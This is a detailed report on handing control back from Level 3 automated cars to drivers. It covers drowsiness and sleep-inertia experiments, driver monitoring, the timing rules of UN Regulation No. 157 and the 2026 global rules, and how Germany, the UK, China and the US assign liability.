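*Tiredness and level 3* (2017), from UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurers' association, describes the clearest available drowsiness experiment, which comes from the Technical University of Braunschweig. Sixty people aged 18 to 87 drove in a simulator without a moving platform, half with automation and half by hand. In each half, 15 had slept normally and 15 had slept for about five hours. The drivers using automation knew they did not have to monitor the system, but had nothing else to do. Trained observers watched their faces on camera and scored their tiredness from 0 to 8 every five minutes, mainly by how long their eyelids stayed closed.

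| Group | When half the drivers were moderately tired |
|---|---|
| Automated, short of sleep | After about 20 minutes |
| Automated, normal sleep | After about 35 minutes |
| Manual, short of sleep | After about 40 minutes |
| Manual, normal sleep | Not within the hour |

Rested people whose car drove itself became tired sooner than sleep-deprived people who drove by hand. Some people in the self-driving cars closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. The sleep-deprived groups drove in the evening with night scenery and the other groups drove by day, so the effect of short sleep cannot be separated from that of the time of day. The comparison between automated and manual driving does not have this problem.

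*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* supports the finding in people who kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier, drifted into sleep more often and reacted more slowly during and after an automated drive than during and after a manual one.

Within one second of the Braunschweig car's takeover request, 90% of the tired drivers had looked at the road. Within three to four seconds, 90% had their hands and feet in place, and within six to seven, 90% had switched the automation off. But it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% had looked at the mirror and the speedometer, up to six seconds longer than drivers who were already in control. Many of them therefore drove for several seconds without having checked the mirror. UDV found that alert drivers absorbed in an engaging task took about as long.

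*Asleep at the automated wheel* appears to report the same experiment. Some of the sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for drivers after a long drive. These averages again make a car look safer than it is, because it took six to seven seconds to cover 90% of drivers.

The drivers handled the braking car about as well as those who had been driving by hand throughout. UDV concludes that 12 to 15 seconds of warning is enough for most tired drivers, and that a Level 3 drive with nothing for the driver to do should last no more than 15 minutes. That limit would rule out most uses of a motorway system, but UDV suggests avoiding it by letting the car keep the driver occupied with a task that the car controls. The screen lock makes this more attractive, because the car can end the task when it issues the request. These findings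 are for mild tiredness and should not be extended to shift workers or lorry drivers, who build up a lack of sleep over days.

### Waking up to a request

Carmakers do not permit sleep at Level 3, but the Braunschweig results show that some drivers will sleep anyway. People who have just woken go through sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor performance.

Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, let 31 drivers fall asleep in a high-quality simulator. They confirmed stable sleep with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and compared each driver's performance with their own when alert. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors during the takeover. They kept their lane very badly for the first three minutes, which is 6.5 kilometres at 130 km/h, and held their speed less steadily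 for at least ten minutes.

*Resync* (2021) summarises two of Wörle's experiments and adds that drivers responded about three seconds more slowly after sleep, and that 60 seconds should be enough for the takeover itself. Driving stays impaired for longer than that, however.

Pilots take planned naps, and NASA's rule for them is to stop at 40 minutes, before deep sleep sets in. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, tested whether such a limit would work in cars. They woke 24 people after 20, 40 or 60 minutes and had them drive through a town. Takeover times grew with the length of the nap, but driving errors did not. Errors were more common after drivers woke from stable or deep sleep.

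Takeover times rose most clearly after light sleep, so someone woken from deep sleep may press the button reasonably soon and then drive badly. This is one more reason not to judge a handback by takeover time. Tomzig and colleagues conclude that a car should estimate the depth of sleep instead of timing the nap. Their drivers had slept only about four hours the night before, so rested people would probably reach deep sleep later.

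Rested drivers seem to recover faster. In *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020), a group woken from an afternoon nap of 15 to 20 minutes drove as well as people who had stayed awake. But the paper concludes that several seconds are too few to adjust the seat, regain control and recover. People take even longer without time pressure. According to the subtitle of *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), a simulator study with nine people and 33 drives, takeover after sleep takes minutes, not seconds.

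Tomzig and colleagues cite a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer resumed duty less than a minute after waking from a nap. Seven passengers were injured, and the incident report named sleep inertia as the main cause. Aviation guidelines advise pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after waking before they resume duty. Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of sleep inertia*, assessed a more cautious planning assumption for Europe's aviation safety agency, that sleep inertia lasts 30 minutes on average and that nobody should expect a pilot to act or make decisions during that time.

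No Level 3 car can give minutes of warning for an unplanned event, so a designer has to keep the driver awake or have the car detect drowsiness early and act.

### What a driver monitoring system can detect

Huysamen and colleagues say a car should judge driver availability by checking whether the driver is in the seat, awake, attentive, busy with another task, or suddenly ill.

The driver's presence is the easiest thing to check. The car can sense whether somebody is in the seat, whether the belt is buckled and how far back the seat is. Seat position matters because people slide the seat back to make room for a laptop, and a driver who cannot return it in time after a request may drive perched on its front edge.

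A camera can monitor wakefulness by tracking the driver's eyelids. The observers in Braunschweig used similar cues, treating closures of up to half a second as a sign of slight tiredness, half a second to a second as moderate, and one to two seconds as severe. Software can time the same closures frame by frame, but it must then convert them into a level of sleepiness. The usual reference is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (struggling to stay awake). Huysamen and colleagues recommend a limit of 7, because drowsy driving appears at that level and above. An EU working group chose 8 for drowsiness warnings in ordinary cars; most fatigue-related accidents occur at that level or above.

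Self-ratings are an unreliable reference because tired people misjudge themselves. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, the Fraunhofer institute IOSB therefore trains its system against EEG recordings. The institute wants to distinguish a driver who is asleep from one who is resting with closed eyes and can take over normally, which is impossible from the eyelids alone.

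The camera also needs a view of the eyes. A driver who looks down at a book may hide them from it, so the tasks a car can allow depend partly on where its cameras are. Huysamen and colleagues also note that a driver may swap driving glasses for reading glasses, and they could not say whether any system would detect the change.

Other sensors, such as heart-rate monitors, can give a misleading picture of alertness. When drivers in Tomzig and colleagues' study woke from stable or deep sleep, their heart rate rose even though their EEG still showed the slow waves of sleepiness. A system that treated a fast pulse as a sign of alertness would classify the groggiest drivers as ready. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act while half asleep raised the drivers' heart rate.

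The largest gap in driver monitoring is the driver who watches the road while thinking about something else. Gaze and head direction show where a person is looking, but Huysamen and colleagues found no technology that could reliably and continuously monitor what they call cognitive attention. A camera would have classified all five drivers who hit the garbage bag in Victor's test-track experiment as attentive. A car could test the driver directly by asking for a button press from time to time, but this would only measure whether the driver responds to the prompt, and frequent checks would annoy people much as false requests do.

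Huysamen and colleagues describe two options for a Level 3 car that detects a drowsy driver. The car can hand back control before the driver passes the sleepiness limit, which puts a tired person in charge, or it can refuse to hand back control until the driver is alert again. If the motorway ends before then, the car has to stop by itself. The second option makes the takeover safer but shifts the risk to wherever the car stops.

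### Predicting how a particular driver will respond

A car that adjusts its warning time to suit the driver must predict the driver's response before it issues the request, because explaining the response afterwards is too late to change the timing. Most of the published accuracy figures look less encouraging once a designer asks three questions about them.

The Delft models predicted takeover time better with data on spare capacity, but drivers rated their spare capacity only after each takeover, so a car could not have used the ratings to make the prediction. The same is true of some of the data on situation awareness.

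A model predicts takeovers better for drivers it has already seen. People differ consistently in how fast they take over and how hard they brake, while the time to collision and the sideways force depend more on the situation. Suppose the takeover times of drivers who are reading have a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds, as in the example of the previous section, and half of that variance comes from lasting differences between people. A model that has seen a driver's earlier takeovers can learn that half, which reduces its typical error to 1.27 seconds, but for a new driver the error is still 1.79 seconds. If an experimenter splits takeovers at random into training and test data, the same people appear in both, and the experimenter reports the lower figure. The higher figure applies to a buyer's first handback. Measuring the error for new drivers requires training the model on some drivers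 and testing it on others, which has not been done for the Delft rule for adapting the time budget.

Failed handbacks are rare. If one in a hundred fails, a model that always predicts success is right 99% of the time but catches no failures. A designer should check what share of the failures the model caught and how many capable drivers it rejected.

*A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* contains body signals, ratings of fatigue and awareness, and takeovers from rested and sleep-deprived people during 30-minute drives. Researchers can use it to test whether signals that a car could measure before a takeover help predict how it goes. However, the drives were monotonous and took place in a simulator, and participants pressed a button at intervals to show that they were awake.

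For now, a car can probably tell a reading driver from an idle one and a very sleepy driver from a rested one, and give the reading or sleepy driver more time. The evidence described here does not support predicting to within a second when a driver new to the car will take over.

### Practice and forgetting

Takeover times drop by about a second between the first attempt and the second. Experimenters mostly remove this gain by having drivers practice before measurement begins. In Braunschweig, each driver had a 12-minute training drive that included a takeover. Drivers in Delft practiced for ten minutes, and Tomzig's drivers repeated a short drive with a takeover request before each of their three sessions.

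Practice probably teaches drivers the procedure, meaning what the signal sounds like and which control switches off the automation. There is less evidence that it teaches them to judge the traffic. Classroom training hardly reduced crashes in Victor's experiments, although it consisted of instruction rather than repeated takeovers.

None of these experiments shows how long the gain lasts. To find out, an experimenter would have to test drivers one, three and six months after training, without a refresher drive. Tomzig's participants returned on different days, but the refresher at the start of each session undid any forgetting.

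Huysamen and colleagues found that people trust the system more and look at the road less as they use it. After half a year, an owner may know the takeover procedure perfectly but be less aware of the driving situation than on the first day.

Whether rare requests also erode driving skill is an open question, and the aviation results that people cite are narrower. Wickens and Kessel's result, for example, concerns a single session, not months without practice. Owners of Level 3 cars still drive in towns and on country roads, so their ordinary steering is unlikely to fade. They do lose practice in the situations the car takes over, such as changing lanes at speed in dense traffic. They get plenty of practice with planned handbacks at motorway exits, but these are easier.

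A carmaker could let owners practise responding to unplanned requests on an empty stretch of road. It would have to announce the requests as exercises, or they would count as false alarms.

### How each choice fails

| Choice | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Purely visual request | Driver's eyes are elsewhere | Drivers who never respond, and who drop out of the average |
| Slow escalation | Strong signals come too late | Responses cluster at the last stage |
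| Long countdown | Driver finishes the video | Takeover times grow with the notice |
| Directional signal | Driver takes the side to mean the opposite | First steering movement goes towards the hazard |
| Locked screen | Driver switches to a phone | More requests reach drivers with a device in hand |
| Very cautious trigger | Many requests are needless | Owners respond later each month, or not at all |
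| Nothing to do on a long drive | Driver gets drowsy | Longer eyelid closures after 15 to 35 minutes |
| Availability judged by gaze | Open-eyed driver is not attending | Late reactions by drivers the car had rated as ready |
| Availability judged by pulse | Stress passes for alertness | Quick takeover, then errors and poor lane keeping |
| Predicted takeover time | Model knows only its test drivers | Error jumps when the test uses new people |
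| Practice at delivery | Gain may fade | First request after a long gap is slower than the last in training |

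## What UN rules require from the request to the stop

UN Regulation No. 157 sets limits on many of these design choices. UN treaty records list 57 parties to it. A carmaker applies for approval to the authority of one party, and that party's technical service (a test organisation) inspects the car. Other parties that apply the regulation recognise the result.

The original version, in force from 22 January 2021, covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. The version in force since 4 January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and also covers buses and lorries. A vehicle may drive itself at more than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop that follows when the driver does not respond.

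### How early the request must come

The regulation also has a general rule that the request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. For an unplanned event or a failure, however, the system can issue the request only after detecting the problem.

How much time a driver gets before an unexpected obstacle therefore depends on how far the car can see. The United Nations text sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². At constant speed, a car covers that range in a few seconds:

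| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Time to cover it | Distance covered in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 2.8 s | 167 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 2.7 s | 222 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 3.2 s | 278 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 4.2 s | 361 m |

A carmaker can fit better sensors than the rules require, but the minimum range is far too short for a driver who is reading to take over in time. The car must therefore be able to stop by itself before a blockage.

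If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead and brakes at once, it needs a steady deceleration of about 4.3 m/s² and stops after 8.3 seconds. By then, the driver may still be putting a book away, and the ten-second wait before the minimum risk manoeuvre has not ended.

### The clock after the request

If the road ahead is clear and the driver does nothing, events follow this timetable:

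| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | Visual signal plus a sound or vibration; the car's own screens stop showing films or games; the car keeps driving |
| Within 4 s | The warning gets stronger and now includes something the driver can feel |
| From 10 s | The minimum risk manoeuvre may start, with hazard lights on |
| 3 s into the manoeuvre | The car may normally begin a lane change |
| 14 s at the earliest, from 60 km/h | Standstill, at 4 m/s² |
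| 19 s at the earliest, from 130 km/h | Standstill, at 4 m/s² |

The last two rows follow from the speed and the braking limit, assuming the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds and then brakes as hard as the rules normally allow.

During the first ten seconds, the car may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane. The one exception is that a short tug of the brakes, used to warn the driver, may bring the car to a halt if it is travelling below 20 km/h. If the car stops, its hazard lights must come on within five seconds.

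The request must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. When the minimum risk manoeuvre starts, the picture must change to show urgency, for instance by flashing red. The rule against purely visual requests agrees with the simulator evidence, in which some drivers on the phone missed them. The four-second limit would matter to many drivers, since on the log-normal curve used earlier for young readers, about a third have not taken over after four seconds.

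The regulation sets no deadline for starting the minimum risk manoeuvre, so a carmaker can have the car wait longer than ten seconds if the road allows it.

### Braking, changing lanes and choosing where to stop

The car may brake harder than 4 m/s² only in very short tugs to rouse the driver or during a severe failure. It has to stop in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. The options include a hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest traffic lane and the lane the car is already in.

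A lane change is allowed only if it lowers the risk. The car normally waits three seconds, but it can start earlier if the hard shoulder is about to end or if the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. It uses its indicators instead of its hazard lights while changing lanes. It should also avoid making a vehicle approaching in the other lane brake harder than 3.7 m/s². The limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s², so the rules allow slightly more disturbance to other traffic to get the car out of the way.

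These limits leave a car braking at 4 m/s² little time to reach the hard shoulder. The car should aim for a sideways acceleration of no more than 1 m/s². On the S-shaped path described earlier, moving 3.5 metres sideways then takes at least 4.7 seconds. With the three-second wait, one lane change ends 7.7 seconds into the manoeuvre and a second at 12.4 seconds. A car that brakes from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² stops after nine seconds. From the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, it needs two lane changes to reach the shoulder, so it has to brake more gently.

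Once the car has stopped, it stays there until someone drives it away. Drivers cannot switch the system on again until they restart the engine, which discourages them from using the automatic stop as a convenience.

### What counts as taking over

The driver must be holding the steering wheel to end automated driving in any of the normal ways, including with the off switch. The switch must resist accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver is holding the wheel when the switch is used. If the driver takes the wheel during a takeover request or a minimum risk manoeuvre without using the switch, one sign of attentiveness, such as looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, is enough for the system to release control.

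A driver who brakes without holding the wheel slows the car but has not taken over. The system keeps steering and issues a takeover request. It responds the same way if the driver uses the accelerator alone or moves the indicator stalk. Many experimenters count a press on the brake pedal as the takeover, so a published takeover time can end before a car approved under the regulation would stop steering.

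The force needed to override the steering must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. The regulation also allows, but doesn't require, the system to weaken or block a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, so a buyer can't assume that every Level 3 car does this. This feature addresses a problem seen in Gold's experiment, where most drivers changed lanes without looking over their shoulder.

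After the takeover, the car must not switch to a Level 2 function that keeps steering or controlling speed. Otherwise a driver might believe the car was still driving, or be unsure which parts of the task it had kept. The car may fade out its steering support, and emergency braking stays on.

### Whether the driver could answer

The system must also check that the driver is available while no request is pending. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt, the system must issue a takeover request.

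A driver who stays in the seat counts as available only if at least two kinds of sign have each shown it within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples of signs are input to a driver-only control, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. Without two such signs, the system must treat the driver as unavailable and immediately give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react appropriately within 15 seconds, the system must issue a takeover request.

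In the slowest case these limits allow, a driver falls asleep just after showing the necessary signs. The system detects this after 30 seconds, warns for 15 seconds and then waits ten more before the minimum risk manoeuvre can start. By then 55 seconds have passed, and at 130 km/h the car has travelled almost two kilometres. That is short enough to keep most people out of deep sleep, since the driver has been warned for the last 25 seconds.

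The test is much weaker for drowsiness. A very tired driver who blinks slowly and shifts in the seat might still give two signs, and the regulation sets no level of sleepiness at which a driver becomes unavailable. The carmaker has to justify its choice of signs with documented evidence, so the quality of the check depends on how closely the technical service examines that evidence. The signs also deliberately do not measure attention to the road, because a Level 3 driver is allowed to read.

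### When there is no time for a transition

The system has to act without the driver when a collision is imminent. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid it. For a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent 28 metres (1.7 seconds) away at 60 km/h and 130 metres (3.6 seconds) away at 130 km/h.

The system then carries out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the obstacle. It may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear, and if swerving is at least as safe as braking. The driver gets only a visual signal, and the system may delay giving up control until the danger has passed. Afterwards it continues driving. A driver watching a film may therefore look up during an emergency stop without needing to do anything.

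The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how little time the regulation assumes. The car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that moves into its lane if the time to collision is longer than

*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term is the distance needed to shed that difference by braking at 6 m/s², divided by *v* to turn it into seconds, and the second allows the system 0.35 seconds to react. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or about 12 metres. The rule applies if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Hardly any driver who was looking away could have helped in that time.

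After a severe failure, the system may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, because it could lose the ability to protect the car. The regulation's examples include a failed brake system, a lost power supply and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Failure of an essential control unit also counts, but failure of a single sensor usually does not. If the car slows at 4 m/s², the driver has nine seconds before it stops from 130 km/h and a little over four from 60 km/h. Harder braking leaves less time.

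During such a failure the system may no longer meet the other requirements, but it must still try to let the driver take over safely. The carmaker must declare which failures it treats this way. The ten-second figure doesn't apply to these failures, so a designer should find out how often they happen.

### What the recorder keeps

Every car approved under the regulation needs a data storage system for automated driving, and the automated driving system must not start unless this recorder works. The recorder stores when the driver switches the driving system on and how the driver ends it. For each takeover request, it stores the reason, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an unbuckled belt or a system failure. It also stores emergency manoeuvres, minimum risk manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures and any occasion when the driving system weakened or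 blocked the driver's input.

Each entry has a date, a time and the software version. The time is given in whole seconds and may be off by one second either way, which is precise enough to show whether the driver responded before the automatic stop began but too coarse to measure a takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The required entries leave out what the driver was doing, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether a slow driver was reading or asleep.

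Even so, a carmaker could use the recorder's data to find out how often ordinary owners fail to answer a request in time, by dividing the number of minimum risk manoeuvres by the number of requests. Simulators cannot supply this rate, which would reflect months of use without an experimenter in the next seat. The carmaker could calculate separate rates for planned and unplanned events, although national law determines who may read the data.

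### Whether ten seconds is enough

The ten-second minimum is usually long enough for drivers to get their hands back on the wheel. On the curve for young drivers who were reading, only 0.8% have not taken over by then. Even so, a commuter who receives 250 requests a year would trigger about two minimum risk manoeuvres annually at that rate. If the car waited 15 seconds, the estimate would fall to one in eight years, so a few extra seconds could greatly reduce the number of automatic stops. Both estimates come from a simulator experiment without the UN rules' stronger warning at four seconds, and using a gamma curve would halve the first.

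The work of Huysamen and Wörle showed, however, that ten seconds is too short for many drivers who are holding something or have just woken up. The availability test is the only part of the regulation that might detect sleeping drivers before they need to take over.

A longer minimum would not help the driver who reacts quickly without understanding the situation. Most of the tired drivers in Braunschweig had their hands and feet ready within four seconds, but many then drove on for several seconds without checking the mirror. Under the regulation, the system can release control once the driver has a hand on the wheel and looks at the road. Such a driver could be in full control after four seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. A designer could also require a glance at the mirror before this kind of release, but a driver who steers deliberately must still be able to override the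 system.

Ten seconds is a poor target for planned events because the car can easily allow more time. At 130 km/h, a car that waits 15 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² has to issue its request about 705 metres before the exit, compared with 524 metres for a ten-second wait. For unplanned events, the extra time may not exist, or the car may have to drive on for longer with a broken sensor. Carmakers should therefore treat the UN figure as a minimum and justify the waiting time separately for each cause of a takeover request. The general duty to provide sufficient time already supports this approach.

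### A stationary car on the motorway

An automatic stop keeps the car from driving on with no one in control, but it may leave the occupants standing in traffic. Suppose a driver is following a lorry that changes lanes at the last moment, revealing the stopped car three seconds ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 60 km/h, the driver stops with about eight metres to spare, but at 130 km/h, the driver hits the stopped car at about 75 km/h.

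This explains much of the reasoning behind the original 60 km/h limit and the later condition that faster systems must be able to change lanes. A car that stops in its lane during a traffic jam adds little danger. But if a slow-speed system reaches the end of its domain because the jam is clearing, and its driver does not respond, it will stop in its lane while the vehicles around it speed up.

The car may not be able to change lanes either, because that takes free space and working sensors. If it has lost part of its rear view or has dense traffic beside it, it may have to stop in its lane. Hazard lights warn only the drivers who can see them. If the person in the car is ill or unconscious, the car will stay there, and remain a danger, until help arrives.

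A short wait therefore produces more needless stops, some of them in live lanes, while a long wait keeps the car moving with a driver who may be unable to take over. To balance these risks, a regulator would need to know how often cars make these stops, where they stop and how often another vehicle hits them. The recorder shows how often cars make these stops, but its required entries do not include where.

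### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum responsible for Regulation No. 157 voted for two texts on automated driving systems in general. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement through which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The two texts are meant to have the same technical requirements. Neither text covers driver assistance, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* points out.

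Published accounts disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date roughly a month away, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026. But under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will be adopted and enter into force six months later, about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object in that time. Until then it is formally a draft, despite the vote in June.

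The global technical regulation has a different status, because establishing it does not make it law anywhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the forum's report of the vote. Eleven countries and the European Union established the text by consensus on 24 June, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text into its national rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

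For handbacks, the most important distinction is between features that need a fallback user and features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules call these ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. A Level 3 motorway system would be an ADSF-1 feature and must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

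This resembles Regulation No. 157, including in some details. Amendments from May 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, set a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the fallback and refer to a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. They also add a requirement that the recorder store images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event. These images would help an investigator see what the driver and the car faced, but if the event is a collision at the end of a ten-second request, they begin three seconds after the request starts and may miss the driver's first reaction.

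### From fixed tests to a safety case

The larger change is in how a carmaker proves that its system is safe. According to the forum's report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The January draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

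A safety case for a handback might start with the claim that drivers can resume control safely from any activity the car permits. The carmaker would have to support this with narrower claims:

- the request reaches a driver who is reading, wearing headphones or holding a phone;
- the car recognises drivers who are too tired to respond;
- nearly all remaining drivers have enough time to look around before they have to act;
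- the car can stop without creating a worse hazard when a driver does not respond.

Each claim needs its own evidence, which can come from the carmaker's simulations, track tests and road trials. An assessor could ask about the slowest 1% of drivers, whereas a stopwatch test would only show that the warning got stronger by the fourth second.

The change is one of degree, because Regulation No. 157 already requires an audit of the carmaker's safety approach and bases the choice of signs that a driver is available on documented evidence. The drawback is that judging a safety case takes expertise, whereas anyone can check whether a car waited ten seconds. A carmaker could fill a safety case with average takeover times from alert volunteers in a simulator. Assessors who accept an average of 2.72 seconds as proof that five seconds of warning is enough would approve a less safe car than the old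 rules allow. Monitoring after sale is the main safeguard against this, since it can show that owners respond more slowly than the volunteers did.

Carmakers may for a time be able to choose between the regimes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if an authority has already approved them under the new regulation. Assessors will also need to agree on what counts as sufficient evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum's experts were still drafting guidance on this in 2026, with a revised version due in September. They also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules.

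## Who is responsible during a handback, and which carmakers still offer it

The UN rules govern what a car does after a takeover request, but national law determines who is responsible for a crash. Criminal guilt and compensation are separate matters, so a driver may avoid prosecution while the car's insurer pays the injured.

One case shows how far the national laws differ. A Level 3 car on a motorway issues a takeover request, but the driver is reading and does not respond. Eight seconds later, the car hits a stationary van and injures the van's occupant. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car should still have been driving itself and should have stopped before a blockage in its lane. The crash therefore suggests a fault in the car as well as a driver who was slow to respond.

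### Germany

Germany has had a law for such cars since 2017. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, the law's term "highly or fully automated" driving covers only SAE Level 3. A government bill from January 2026 would shorten the term to "automated driving".

Under Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe in *§§ 1*, whoever switches the system on remains the driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. The driver must take over when the system requests it, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

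A driver who reads before a takeover request is not negligent, but one who falls asleep probably is. After the request, German law requires the driver to take over *unverzüglich*. The German government's review of the law, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), explains this as "without culpable hesitation". Courts have to judge this case by case, because the law doesn't specify a number of seconds.

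Compensation depends much less on timing. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage even if not at fault. The only exception is force majeure, which generally does not include a technical defect. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver can prove that they took due care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and the limit for injuries is €10 million when the automated system was driving, twice the usual amount.

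In the example, the insurer pays the van's occupant even if the driver did nothing wrong. To avoid personal liability, the driver has to show that failing to respond for eight seconds was not culpable. According to the curve used earlier, about 3% of young readers take longer than eight seconds, so a court could consider the driver slow but still accept that a careful person might take that long.

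In Germany, the insurer pays first and must then try to recover the money from the carmaker, so S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is too simple. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that these claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. A new EU directive should help because it explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

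### The United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates a new legal status, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives.

This immunity lasts through the transition period, which starts with the takeover request and has a set length. Once the period ends, the user-in-charge is responsible for the car's driving, even if they have not touched the controls. The immunity continues, however, if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who did not respond.

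The outcome of the example depends on the length of the transition period. If the period is ten seconds, the user-in-charge is still immune when the car hits the van at second 8. If it is six seconds, the immunity ended two seconds before the crash, and the defence would have to argue that the car handled the non-response unsafely.

The government had not yet set the length of this period when it published *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence on whether there should be a stated minimum and whether different situations need different rules. The Act requires a period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, so far as the minister considers this reasonably practicable. The user therefore needs to know how the request works, and *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, infers that each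 authorisation should make this clear.

The accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that their immunity had not ended with the transition period. For the exception, they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A recorder that stores time in whole seconds, as the UN rules allow, may be too coarse to show whether a crash happened before the deadline if it was within about a second of it.

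Immunity covers how the car drives but not the condition of the person in it. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, users-in-charge must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat. They may use the car's own screen but not a mobile phone. The simulator evidence on handheld devices supports this restriction.

The immunity does not settle who compensates the van's occupant. An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay first when a car causes an accident while driving itself.

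### China

China has published a mandatory safety standard for passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and is separately revising its traffic law. The standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

The standard requires the system to drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. For handbacks, the most important requirement is that a Level 3 car monitor whether the driver is able to take over, as *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports in the newspaper Beijing Business Today. The same report says the standard specifies when the car must start its own minimum-risk strategy and obliges carmakers to explain the system's limits and the driver's changing role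 to users. Inspectors will assess the carmaker's safety management and its safety file, and an independent test organisation will run simulations and track and road tests.

The standard is a condition for selling a car, so it does not by itself assign blame for a crash, but it could matter in court after July 2027. If the driver in the example had been asleep and the car had not detected it, the victim could argue that the car failed a mandatory requirement.

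Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reported in August that Beijing appeared inclined to make the carmaker responsible for violations and crashes while Level 3 functions are active. Under that approach, the carmaker would be responsible for the collision at second 8 if the system still counts as active after an unanswered request. If the request itself shifted responsibility, the driver would be responsible. The draft may change before it becomes law.

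### The United States

The United States has no national rule that divides responsibility during a handback. The federal documents that the German government reviewed in 2021 were strategy papers and voluntary guidelines, one of which gave states examples for their own legislation. Liability for crashes falls mainly under state law.

S&P Global points out that the United States never formally banned hands-free driving, so companies such as Tesla could sell it while the driver stayed liable. That arrangement does not suit a Level 3 car, whose driver is allowed to look away. The van's occupant could sue the driver for negligence and the carmaker for a defective product, and a court would have to decide how a careful driver responds to a takeover request. Evidence on takeover times would matter more in states without a specific rule than in Britain, because those states have no fixed transition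 period to protect the driver.

| | The driver at second 8 | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
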